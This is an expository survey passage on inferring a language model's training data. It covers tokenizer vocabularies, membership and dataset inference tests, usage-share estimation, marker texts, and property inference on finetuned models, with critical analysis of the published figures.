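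Investigators can still get tokenizers for many newer models. Open-weight models have to include one to be usable, and OpenAI published the gpt-oss tokenizer in its public software library. Tong and colleagues list download pages for the tokenizers of Gemini, Nemotron and DeepSeek. Before using a tokenizer, an investigator should check whether its merge list matches an older tokenizer's.

### Unusual tokens in newer vocabularies

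Single tokens can show that the sample contained a certain kind of text, even when its share is too small for the linear program to estimate. GPT-4o's vocabulary became notorious soon after its release in 2024 because many of its longest Chinese tokens were advertising phrases from pornography and gambling sites.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had a panel of six experts label every token in that vocabulary with more than two Chinese characters. For other vocabularies they used a language model that they had finetuned on the panel's labels. They counted a token as polluted if it came from pornography, gambling, unofficial games or video sites, or was otherwise strange or useless:

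| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.77% |
| Qwen 2, 2.5 and 3 | 48 | 1.00% |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |

The OpenAI row includes GPT-5 and gpt-oss, which have the same Chinese tokens because they use the same vocabulary. Finding these tokens in GPT-5 is therefore not evidence that OpenAI trained it on spam.

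The 46.6% also can't be read as the share of spam in GPT-4o's Chinese data, because a phrase becomes a long token only if it recurs often in exactly the same form, and advertisements repeat phrases this way far more than ordinary writing does. Zhang and colleagues found one Chinese news page in a public dataset, mC4, on which a gambling phrase from GPT-4o's vocabulary appeared 67 times. They suggest that the zero for GPT-3.5 may reflect cleaner data, but Hayase and colleagues estimated the share of Chinese in that tokenizer's sample at 0.0%, and with so little Chinese text, few long Chinese tokens of any kind could form.

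*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) reports that "socialism with Chinese characteristics" is a prominent GPT-4o token, and treats this as a sign that much of the data came from state-controlled media. But writers repeat official slogans word for word, so the token shows that the data included such text, not that it included a lot of it.

Zhang and colleagues tried to turn tokens into amounts. Byte-pair encoding creates common tokens earlier, so a token's position in the vocabulary is a rough guide to its frequency. They fitted curves of the form

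frequency = a × position^b

to tokenizers trained on four public datasets, then used the curves to estimate the polluted share of the Chinese text in mC4. The estimate was 3.13% and the true share was 2.14%. That is the right order of magnitude, but about half as high again as the truth.

For GPT-4o, they used the token at position 185,946, which contains the name of a Japanese adult-film performer, to estimate that pages related to the performer made up about 0.5% of the model's Chinese training data. To check this, they added such pages to the Pile until they made up 0.5% of it, then trained a new tokenizer, in which the name appeared at position 181,497. The two positions are close, but the Pile is mostly English, and the check used 0.5% of the whole dataset instead of 0.5% of its Chinese text. If Chinese made up 0.8% of GPT-4o's tokenizer sample, as Hayase and colleagues estimate, 0.5%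 of the Chinese text would be only 0.004% of the whole sample.

Zhang and colleagues also state that the name appeared about 2.6 times as often as a Chinese word for "hello". The two tokens are only about 2,700 places apart in a vocabulary of 200,000, so the fitted curve should give them nearly equal frequencies. The difference seems to arise because their formula multiplies frequency by length. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, which accounts for a factor of 2.5.

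Unusual tokens can also show where the tokenizer's data and the model's data differ. GPT-4o correctly repeated 96.0% of normal long Chinese tokens but only 54.2% of the polluted ones. Zhang and colleagues assume that the spam was in the pretraining data but not in later training. Alternatively, OpenAI could have built the tokenizer from unfiltered text and removed the spam before training the model, which would leave the model with tokens it had rarely or never seen.

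With open weights, investigators can look directly for tokens that never occurred in training. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and a common training technique called weight decay gradually shrinks the embeddings of unused tokens. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports that about 936 tokens in gpt-oss have very small embeddings. These are reserved tokens and a few individual bytes, so they don't point to any subject that OpenAI removed between building the tokenizer and training the model.

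### Testing for a particular dataset

The linear program estimates the shares of broad domains. Tong and colleagues (USENIX Security, August 2026) instead tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular website was in a tokenizer's training sample, a form of membership inference. They took 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites in C4 and trained tokenizers on a random half of the sites. The attacker then had to decide whether each site was in that half.

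The paper's best method, vocabulary overlap, uses 96 reference tokenizers, which took a little over two hours to train. For each site, the attacker finds the tokens that distinguish the reference tokenizers trained with that site's data from those trained without it. The attacker then checks which group the target tokenizer's vocabulary resembles more.

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) improved on this with a method that needs only 8 to 20 reference tokenizers. The method splits the site's text with the target tokenizer and measures how much of it consists of tokens that few reference tokenizers contain. It then subtracts the amount expected if the site had not been in the sample.

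The usual measure for such tests is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5:

| Method | 80,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of merge order | 0.493 | 0.495 |
| Compression of the site's text | 0.507 | 0.509 |
| Vocabulary overlap | 0.693 | 0.771 |
| Rare tokens | 0.750 | 0.875 |

Merge order, which the linear program relies on, is useless for detecting a single website. Jain, Upman and Gowda explain why with a simple model in which a string enters the vocabulary if it occurs often enough, say 100 times. A product name that occurs 30 times on one site and 80 times in the rest of the sample becomes a token only if the sample includes that site. A common word becomes a token whether or not the site is included. The average site supplied only about 0.05% of the training text, too little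 to change the order of common merges, whereas a domain with 20% of the text affects the order of thousands of them.

This explanation also fits the other results. Both methods work better with larger vocabularies, which include rarer tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000, vocabulary overlap reached 0.882 for sites with 800 to 1,200 pages, which have more chances to push a rare string over the threshold. When Tong and colleagues inserted an invented string 40 times into a single document, their methods detected the document every time.

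A positive result is more useful than a negative one. With a vocabulary of 200,000 and a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members, the rare-token method finds 36.8% of the members. Half the sites in the test were members, so about 97% of the flagged sites were in the sample. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, that figure would fall to 27%. With a vocabulary of 80,000 and the same false-positive rate, the rare-token method finds 23.5% of the members, fewer than the 26.8% that vocabulary overlap finds.

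Both groups also tested defences. Deleting every token that occurred fewer than 64 times in the sample lowered the AUC from 0.771 to 0.717 for vocabulary overlap and from 0.875 to 0.768 for the rare-token method. When the merge order was randomised during training, an attacker who knew about the defence had an AUC of about 0.71. However, deleting tokens sometimes made the rare-token method more accurate. At 80,000 tokens, its AUC rose from 0.750 to 0.823 when the developer removed tokens that occurred fewer than 32 times. Jain, Upman and Gowda refitted the method's weights for the altered tokenizers but used one fixed set for the intact ones, so part of the method's performance may depend on the refitting.

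Nearly all of this evidence comes from English web pages in one dataset, though Tong and colleagues also tested a target tokenizer trained on the Pile with reference data from C4, and vocabulary overlap still reached 0.757. Tokenizer reuse is a bigger complication for real models. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer, so any website this test detects was in the sample used to train that tokenizer, but OLMo's developers may never have used it.

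## Estimating how much of a known dataset was used

Investigators can run tests on the models themselves that are similar to the website tests for tokenizers. An investigator with a candidate dataset, such as a newspaper's archive, can try to estimate how much of it, if any, the developer trained on by checking whether the model predicts those texts better than similar texts that the developer didn't use.

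The methods below estimate how much of the dataset was used, which is different from the dataset's share of the training mixture. If a developer used 60% of a 10-billion-token archive once, in a run of a trillion tokens, the archive makes up 0.6% of the training mixture. Converting between the two figures also requires the length of the run and the number of passes over the data, which these methods don't estimate.

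### From loss to a membership score

Most of these methods build on membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) defined the task and treated it as a classification problem, in which a second model learns to distinguish the target model's behaviour on its training data from its behaviour on other data. Researchers call such tests attacks because they can also expose private records.

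For a language model, the usual starting point is the average loss per token on a document. Training lowers this loss on the training documents, so a low value is a sign of membership. On its own it is a poor sign, because predictable text has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared the plain loss with four scores that try to correct for this:

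- **Reference model:** subtract another model's loss on the same text.
- **zlib:** divide the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression.
- **Neighbourhood:** subtract the average loss on slightly altered copies of the text.
- **Min-K%:** average only over the tokens that the model found least likely.

In the likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, the investigator trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large collection, so about half of them are trained on any given document. For each document, the investigator fits one distribution to the losses of the models trained on it and another to the losses of the rest. The score is the density of the target model's loss on the document under the first distribution divided by its density under the second.

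Suppose the losses on a document follow a bell curve centred at 2.9 for models that trained on it and at 3.0 for models that didn't, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target's loss is 2.9, the score is 1/e^(−0.5), or 1.65. If the document had an even chance of being in the training data, this score raises the probability to 62%. A difference of one standard deviation is far from enough to establish whether the target trained on a particular document.

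### Measured strength on language models

Duan and colleagues tested the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, comes with held-out text from the same sources. The table gives the AUC for the 12-billion-parameter version trained on deduplicated data. Guessing scores 0.5:

| Source | Loss | Reference model | zlib | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
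| Common Crawl | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.517 | 0.521 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.506 | 0.512 |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.521 | 0.530 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.485 | 0.512 | 0.481 | 0.495 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.690 | 0.683 |

Most of these results are close to chance, with GitHub the exception. Luo and colleagues give such uneven performance as one reason not to estimate a mixture by counting hits.

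Duan and colleagues give two main reasons why these tests are weak. First, developers train models on enormous collections and use most documents only about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Second, held-out text overlaps with the training data. In the Pile, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an average held-out Wikipedia text also occur in the training data, and for GitHub the figure is 76.9%. The tests are also sensitive to small edits. When Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in training documents, the tests often classified the edited copies as unseen more confidently than text the model had never seen.

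Those attacks used at most one reference model. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a stronger attack would succeed. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on parts of C4, then ran LiRA with 128 reference models against targets trained for one pass on a typical amount of data. The AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Using twice as many reference models barely helped.

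Even the most confident results contained many mistakes. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores for one model, 287 were not in its training data. For many documents, the decision about whether they were in the training data also depended so much on randomness in training that Hayes and colleagues couldn't distinguish it statistically from a coin flip.

The attack works better when a model trains on the same data more than once. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Against a larger model trained for ten passes, the AUC was 0.797. Membership tests should therefore work best on the small datasets that developers repeat, such as Wikipedia in LLaMA-1.

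The scores that outsiders can compute are still improving. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) tracks how well the model predicts successive parts of a text, and reports much better results than earlier attacks. But even LiRA finds only a limited signal under ordinary training conditions, and nobody outside a leading laboratory could train 128 copies of the laboratory's model to run it.

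### Success that came from dates

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of 0.7 or 0.8 on large models. Many of these studies used Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff date as members and newer articles as non-members. The two groups differ in subject as well as in whether the model trained on them.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, tested the two explanations on a benchmark of this kind, on which Min-K% had an AUC close to 0.7 for Pythia. They replaced the older articles with Wikipedia text that Pythia's developers had held out of training. The AUC was still 0.7, even though neither set now contained any training data. When both sets came from the same period, the AUC was close to 0.5.

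Das, Zhang and Tramèr made the same point in *Blind baselines beat membership inference attacks for foundation models*. A blind baseline classifies texts without querying the model. If it separates training texts from other texts better than the attack does, the attack's score is no evidence that the model remembers anything. Meeus and colleagues tried to remove the difference between the two groups by comparing arXiv papers from the month before a model's cutoff with papers from the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell these papers apart.

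Mismatched dates can cause a large error. If the scores of the older and newer articles follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.7 means that a threshold flagging half of the newer articles flags 77% of the older ones. An investigator who calibrated on the newer articles would expect 50% false positives and would mistake the other 27 percentage points for evidence that the developer trained on the older articles, even if the developer used none of them.

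### Dataset inference

A score that separates individual documents poorly can still give clear evidence about a large group of texts. Suppose training documents score 0.09 standard deviations higher on average than unused ones, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.525. With 1,000 documents in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.045 standard deviations. The expected difference is therefore two standard errors, and a difference at least that large would occur only about 2% of the time if the groups did not differ.

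Maini, Yaghini and Papernot introduced this approach for image classifiers in *Dataset Inference* (2021). They proved that, for a linear model, tests on single examples get weaker as the training set grows, while the pooled test does not. In their experiments, 50 examples were enough to identify, with more than 99% confidence, a model built from the owner's data.

Maini and colleagues adapted the method to language models:

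1. The owner supplies the suspect texts, plus comparison texts from the same distribution that the developer can't have seen.
2. The investigator computes 52 membership scores for every text.
3. On one part of the texts, a linear regression learns which scores help to separate the suspect texts from the comparison texts.
4. The investigator applies the fitted regression to the remaining texts and runs a t-test on the difference in averages.

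The regression matters because no single score worked on every source. With 1,000 texts on each side, the method detected the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile at a significance threshold of 0.1, often with p-values below 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough.

Maini and colleagues also compared pairs of unused samples and found no false positives. This is encouraging, but even if the true false positive rate were 14%, twenty independent tests would produce no false positives about 5% of the time. The comparisons also used only 500 texts per sample, which made spurious differences harder to detect.

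The comparison texts are the weak point in practice, because the test detects any difference of a few hundredths of a standard deviation, whatever its cause. Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could use unpublished drafts, but drafts are usually less polished than the final version, and the model may predict polished prose better. Adding more texts would make this false result more statistically significant.

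Dataset inference also gives only a yes-or-no result. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?*, found that the results were inconsistent when a developer had used part of a dataset. A test could detect use when the developer had used 50% of the dataset but not when the developer had used 60%.

### Dataset usage cardinality inference

To estimate the share itself, Tong and colleagues developed dataset usage cardinality inference, or DUCI. It runs a membership test on every item in the dataset, counts the flags and corrects the count for the test's mistakes:

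estimated share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

This is the two-domain correction for a classifier, with "used" and "not used" as the domains. To measure the test's true and false positive rates, the investigator trains at least one reference model on a random half of the dataset, using the developer's training procedure. The true positive rate is the fraction of that half that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the fraction of the other half that it flags.

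In the main experiments, the dataset was 500 images within a training set of 25,000. Tong and colleagues tried 21 true shares from 0% to 100%, trained 30 networks for each, and reported the average error at the worst share. Always answering 50% would score 50 points on this measure. These are some of their results, in percentage points:

| Images and network | Raw count, 1 reference model | DUCI, 1 reference model | Raw count, 42 models | DUCI, 42 models |
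|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 48.2 | 18.4 | 28.9 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 16.1 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Wide ResNet | 14.8 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 1.8 |

The correction nearly always helps, often by a lot. The paper's summary gives a maximum error below 10 points, but the error for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 was 11.3 points even with eight reference models. On a small network, DUCI with 42 reference models had an error of 2.7 points, about the same as an idealised likelihood method that needed 630.

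The formula assumes that the developer chose items independently of how easily the test detects them. Suppose half of a dataset is memorable, with a true positive rate 40 points above the false positive rate, and the other half is forgettable, with a gap of only 10 points. The average gap is 25 points. If the developer used only the memorable half, the share of items flagged is 20 points above the false positive rate, so the estimate is 20/25, or 80%, although the true share is 50%. If the developer used only the forgettable half, the true share is still 50% but the estimate is 20%.

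Developers filter data by quality, so the part of a dataset they use could easily be a non-random sample. Tong and colleagues simulated this by favouring either the most or the least informative images, and their method's error rose from 6.2 to about 11 points. The best likelihood method had an error of more than 60 points. Splitting the dataset into groups with similar detection rates and correcting each group separately reduces the bias.

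### A test on books

Tong and colleagues also tried DUCI on text. They finetuned GPT-2 on the opening parts of books first published in 2023, which the original model could not have seen, and estimated how much of each book they had used. The errors are in percentage points, and the last column is the error of a blind guess:

| True share | Raw count | DUCI | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
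| 0% | 33.5 | 16.8 | 50 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 15.7 | 30 |
| 40% | 12.0 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 80% | 12.9 | 4.5 | 30 |
| 100% | 24.5 | 5.7 | 50 |
| Average | 18.5 | 9.0 | 30 |

DUCI's average error was less than a third of the blind guess's, so it clearly measured something about the books. It was least accurate for books the model had never seen, which is where an author would most need accuracy. Its estimates for those books were off by 17 percentage points on average, so an estimate of 15% or 20% would be no basis for an accusation.

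The conditions also made membership much easier to detect than it would be after a single pass of pretraining. Finetuning went over the text three times, and the final loss was much lower on training text (about 3.2) than on other text (about 4.0).

### What a weak test does to the estimate

As with any classifier, the correction magnifies noise when the two rates are close, which is a severe problem for pretraining data. If a test flags 6% of used documents and 5% of unused ones, the flagged share of 10,000 documents has a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points. Dividing by the one-point gap gives the estimated share a standard error of 22 points or slightly more, even if the investigator knows both rates exactly.

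A small error in the assumed true and false positive rates can cause a large error in the estimate. Suppose the investigator assumes rates of 6% and 5%, but the actual rates are 6.5% and 5.5%. If the developer used none of the dataset, the test flags 5.5% of its documents, and the formula gives (5.5 − 5)/(6 − 5), so the investigator estimates that 50% of the dataset was used. Testing more documents would make the investigator more confident in this wrong answer.

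A better threshold helps. The following figures assume bell-curve scores, 10,000 documents and a true share of 50%, and the last column keeps the gap between the rates fixed:

| Test | False and true positive rates | Standard error | Effect of a half-point error in the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC 0.525, strict threshold | 5% and 6% | 23 points | 50 points |
| AUC 0.525, middle threshold | 48.2% and 51.8% | 14 points | 14 points |
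| AUC 0.58, middle threshold | 44.4% and 55.6% | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC 0.70, middle threshold | 35.5% and 64.5% | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |

The third row corresponds to the best Wikipedia result for Pythia and the fourth to LiRA's best result after one pass. An owner with a large archive could therefore get a useful estimate even from a weak test, provided the false positive rate were known to within a fraction of a percentage point. The date experiments show that this is hard to achieve, because a mismatch between old and new articles can shift the rate by 27 points.

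### Doing without reference models

DUCI gets its rates from reference models, and training these soon takes too much compute. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training one reference model for an image generator with 1.5 billion parameters takes more than 1,500 hours on an A100 processor. The paper's method takes about 42 minutes for 1,000 images.

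The method creates unused examples by using a different kind of image generator to make a variation of each suspect image. Generated images have telltale fine detail, so the investigator also passes the suspect images through the generator's compression step, which gives them similar detail. The remaining differences in membership scores should then come mainly from training. A mixture proportion estimator takes the generated images as the known component and estimates how much of the suspect set resembles them, and the remainder is the estimated share used in training.

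The average error was 5.8 points on one large model and below 10 on most of the others. However, Łapacz and colleagues left out the case in which the developer used none of the images, because they reasoned that yes-or-no tests already cover it. Their evaluation would therefore not penalise an estimator that reports 10% for an unused dataset, even though that result would falsely implicate the developer. They tested only image generators. A version for text would need paraphrases that match the originals in every respect a language model can detect, and the Maini swap shows that even a small mismatch can mislead a membership test.

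### Whether such tests can prove use

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more general objection, also about the false positive rate. To convince a judge, a data owner needs to show how often the test would falsely implicate a developer who had left the data out. Measuring that directly means training the same model repeatedly without the data. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model because they don't know the rest of the training set or the training procedure, and they couldn't afford the runs.

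Testing other texts that the developer didn't use can't establish the false positive rate for a particular article, even when the dates match. Suppose half of all training runs without that article would still give it a low loss, while every other unused article always gets a high loss. The false positive rate for that article is 50%, but testing the others would give an estimate of zero.

Meeus and colleagues chose articles from just before and after the cutoff date, which makes the two groups more alike but covers only a few weeks of publications. The developer may also have last collected articles from that source a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the tested articles is in the training data even though older ones are. Some developers also add data from after the official cutoff, so articles assumed to be unused may have been used.

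Comparing a model's predictions on a published book with its predictions on unpublished drafts can produce false evidence that the model was trained on the book, because publication also changes the rest of the internet. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list and could equally well have written about Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages, but not on the books, would still predict sentences about Harry Potter better than the same sentences about Leo Osborne.

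This last argument is very strong for famous works and much weaker for an obscure dataset that nobody quotes. The argument as a whole applies to the models that people sue over, but not to DUCI's experiments, where the investigators could train models with and without the data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already described how a developer might respond in court, by showing that the test also flags examples that closely resemble the training data but were never used in training. Even *idSCD* (2026), which proposes a dataset test for investigators with access to a model's internals, advises readers to treat its results as statistical evidence, not definitive proof.

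### Marker texts

An owner can get around the problem by adding randomness before publication. For example, a newspaper could draw one string at random from a list of 1,000 meaningless strings and hide it in an article's web page, where only a crawler would find it. It could later compute the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and rank them from lowest to highest.

If the developer did not train on the page, the model does not depend on which of the 1,000 strings was drawn, so the chance that the published string ranks among the best k is at most k/1,000. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the newspaper claims a match only if its string is in the top ten. Zhang and colleagues point out that this bound holds for any model and any training procedure, so the test requires no retraining. A meaningless string also has little influence on what other people write, which avoids the Harry Potter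 problem.

The guarantee also holds for pooled tests. If the newspaper draws a separate string for each of 100 articles, the average percentile rank for a model trained on none of the strings is about 50, with a standard error of 2.9. An average of 42 or lower would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time, so the pooled result can be significant even if no single string has a remarkable rank.

Marker texts can also give a lower bound on the share used. Let r be the known false positive rate and μ the share of marked articles whose strings pass the threshold. The true positive rate can't exceed 100%, so the share used is at least (μ − r)/(1 − r). If 20% of the strings rank in the top 5%, the developer used at least about 16% of the marked articles. The real share could be far higher, because the model may have memorized only a few of the strings it was trained on. Measuring how many would require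 reference models.

Several related methods rest on the same idea. *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (2024) combines a marking step with any membership test and lets the data owner set the rate of false detections. *Data Taggants* (2025), from Meta, criticises earlier marking methods mainly for lacking a guarantee against false positives. Zhang and colleagues also endorse watermarks, which favour a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary to spread the random signal over a text's ordinary words.

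Hidden strings don't help with text that is already online without them. A developer can also strip them when cleaning web pages, and a string that appears only once in the training data may leave no measurable trace. A positive result shows that the string was in the training data, but the developer could have taken it from a site that copied the marked article.

### Verbatim extraction

For unmarked text, Zhang and colleagues accept one other kind of proof, which is to make the model reproduce a long passage. If an investigator tries a limited number of prompts, and each has an enormous number of plausible continuations, a model that never saw the passage has almost no chance of producing it. The false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts divided by the number of plausible continuations. This estimate treats all continuations as equally likely, which is only approximately true,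 so the passage should be long and unpredictable, unlike the continuation of "1 2 3 4", and the prompt should not reveal it.

But extraction fails for most training data. Hayes and colleagues tried it on the documents that LiRA had most confidently and correctly identified as members. Even for the document that was easiest to extract, an investigator would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens.

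## Estimating a finetuning mixture from weights and reference models

A developer's finetuning data should be easier to study than its pretraining data, because there is much less of it and the developer often trains the model on it several times. For many open models, the base and finetuned weights are both public, so an investigator can calculate exactly how finetuning changed the weights. Researchers have used this kind of evidence to estimate each domain's share of the data, to find other text that affects a model similarly, and to identify the data's subject. These tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a method can correctly identify medical advice as the subject without showing whether it made up a tenth of the data or all of it.

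### Training a model to read other models

Most methods for estimating shares follow a recipe from distribution inference. Suppose an investigator wants to know what proportion of a medical chatbot's finetuning conversations involved female patients. The steps are:

1. Collect similar conversations and build many datasets from them with known proportions, such as 20%, 30% and so on up to 80%.
2. Train a reference model on each dataset.
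3. Summarise each reference model as a list of numbers taken from its weights or its output.
4. Train a second model, the meta-classifier, to predict the proportion from the numbers.
5. Compute the same numbers for the chatbot and give them to the meta-classifier.

The method goes back to *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2015), which used a meta-classifier to answer yes-or-no questions about training data, such as whether a speech recogniser was trained only on speakers with Indian accents. The meta-classifier used the recogniser's parameters for one speech sound at a time and reached 91% accuracy, compared with 76% for always answering "no". Using only the five most informative sounds raised its accuracy to 97%.

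In another test, the meta-classifier predicted whether an internet traffic classifier had been trained on visits to Google. It was right 96% of the time, but the traffic classifier was a support vector machine, which stores some of its training examples as part of the model. The meta-classifier was therefore partly reading the training data itself. Ateniese and colleagues also acknowledge that they used strongly biased training sets, which a commercial developer would be unlikely to use.

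Neural networks are harder to read because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Someone could rearrange a layer of 100 neurons in more than 10¹⁵⁷ ways without changing what the network computes. Two reference models trained on the same proportions can therefore have very different lists of weights. Ganju, Wang and colleagues solved this in 2018 by treating each layer as a set. As *Lessons Learned* (2022) explains, a small network processes the neurons of each layer, and another network combines the results for all the layers. The method adds up the outputs for the neurons within a layer, so their order makes no difference. According to the survey *Inference Attacks* (2024), this raised the lowest accuracy by 30 percentage points and the highest by 27.

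### How large a difference is detectable

Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, found that much of this success came from flaws in the experiments. Ganju and colleagues had reported 97% accuracy at telling whether a model was trained on census records that were 38% or 65% women. Suri and Evans reproduced this result under the original conditions, then removed the overlap between the investigator's and developer's data and gave all the datasets the same size and label balance. Accuracy fell to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The original meta-classifier had apparently detected some other difference between the datasets.

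They next measured how far apart two proportions must be before an attack can tell them apart with at least 75% accuracy. They also trained meta-classifiers to estimate the proportion directly. The typical errors below are the square roots of their mean squared errors, in percentage points, and the last column is calculated from the proportions they tested:

| Data and property | Smallest difference detected | Typical error of the estimate | Typical error of always answering 50% |
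|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, women | 50 | 23 | 32 |
| Census records, white people | 60 | 30 | 32 |
| Celebrity photos, women | 50 | 17 | 32 |
| Celebrity photos, young people | 60 | 22 | 32 |
| X-rays of hands, female patients | 20 | 3 | 20 |

The X-ray result shows that the recipe can work very well, but for the other properties an investigator could detect only very large differences. Suri and Evans note that the estimates for race in the census data were barely better than a blind guess.

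They also express each result as a number of leaked examples, which is the size of the random sample from the training data that would estimate the proportion with the same expected squared error. If the true proportion is α and the squared error is ω, this number is α(1 − α)/ω. They report at least five leaked examples for every property and describe the attacks as quite successful in most cases. But always answering 50% would score an average of 7.9 over true proportions of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and its score at exactly 50% would be infinite. A score of five or six is therefore no evidence that the meta-classifier learned anything.

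These experiments used 800 reference models for each proportion, far too many to train for a large language model.

### Finetuned language models

An approach that takes less compute is to count how often a property appears in a model's output, as in the estimates of pretraining mixtures. *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2021) introduced distribution inference for image generators. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models and compared it with a version of the reference-model method.

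They finetuned three language models on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, of which 30%, 50% or 70% involved female patients. They used three datasets for each proportion, which gave nine finetuned versions of each model. They did this once by training the models to predict the whole conversation, and once by training them to predict only the doctor's answer, as developers often do for question-answering assistants.

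The generation method gives the model prompts such as "Hi, Chatdoctor, I have a medical question", collects 2,000 texts for each of three prompts, and uses GPT-4o to label the patient's gender. The word-frequency method needs 35 to 42 reference models. Its meta-classifier estimates the proportion from how often selected words, such as "his" and "ovaries", appear in the generated text. These are the average errors over the three proportions, in percentage points:

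| Base model | Trained to predict | Generated text | Word frequencies | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | Whole conversation | 2.6 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Pythia | Whole conversation | 3.8 | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3 | Whole conversation | 1.1 | 3.9 | 13.3 |
| Llama-1 | Doctor's answers | 17.8 | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| Pythia | Doctor's answers | 26.8 | 13.1 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3 | Doctor's answers | 14.5 | 8.8 | 13.3 |

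When the model was trained on whole conversations, counting its output worked very well, and reference models added nothing. When it was trained only on the answers, counting was worse than a blind guess for all three models.

Patients mostly reveal their gender in their own messages. Finetuning only on the answers doesn't train the model to write those messages, so it still writes them based on what it learned in pretraining. For the Llama-1 versions finetuned on data in which 30% of patients were women, the error was 36.5 points, so the average estimate was about 67%. Before finetuning, the same base model produced female patients 64% of the time. The estimate therefore reflected Meta's pretraining data rather than the finetuning mixture.

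Word frequencies still carried some information in this case, perhaps because doctors' answers mention symptoms and organs that are more common in one sex. However, the investigator has to know which base model the developer used. Huang and colleagues also used Llama-3 reference models to study a finetuned Llama-1. The mismatch made little difference when the target was finetuned on whole conversations, but a notable difference when it was finetuned on only the answers.

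They then estimated the shares of conversations about mental disorders, digestive disorders and childbirth in a larger dataset of 50,000 conversations. For the Llama-3 models trained on whole conversations, the generation method was off by 0.6, 1.8 and 4.6 percentage points. Counting the output of the model before finetuning gave errors of 3.5, 4.6 and 10.3 points, so the finetuned models' output clearly carried some information about the data. But the 4.6-point error for childbirth is large, given that childbirth made up 10.6% of the conversations. Before finetuning, Llama-3 produced childbirth conversations only 0.3% of the time, and finetuning seems to have raised that only part of the way to the true share.

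All the models in this second experiment had the same true shares, so a lucky guess could look like an accurate estimate. When Huang and colleagues asked a finetuned Llama-1 what percentage of the dataset concerned digestive disorders, its answer was within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, closer than any other method. Its answer to the same question about childbirth was off by 9.2 points. Llama-3's answers about digestive disorders were off by 13 to 14 points.

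### Rare properties and later training

A year later, the same group tested a rarer property in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026). They finetuned Qwen-2.5-7B on medical calculations, with a formula for kidney function in 3%, 5% or 7% of the examples. When the model learned the whole text, the generation method had an average error of 1.0 percentage point, little better than the 1.3 points from always answering 5%. When the model learned only the answers, the error was 21 points.

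Their main purpose was to test a way of hiding the proportions. They used preference training, in which a developer rewards some of a model's outputs over others, to push the share of female patients in the output towards 50%. The finetuning data stayed the same. For models trained on whole conversations, the errors changed as follows, with DPO and GRPO as two common types of preference training:

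| Later training | Generated text | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
| DPO | 17.4 points | 6.9 points |
| GRPO | 13.6 points | 8.2 points |

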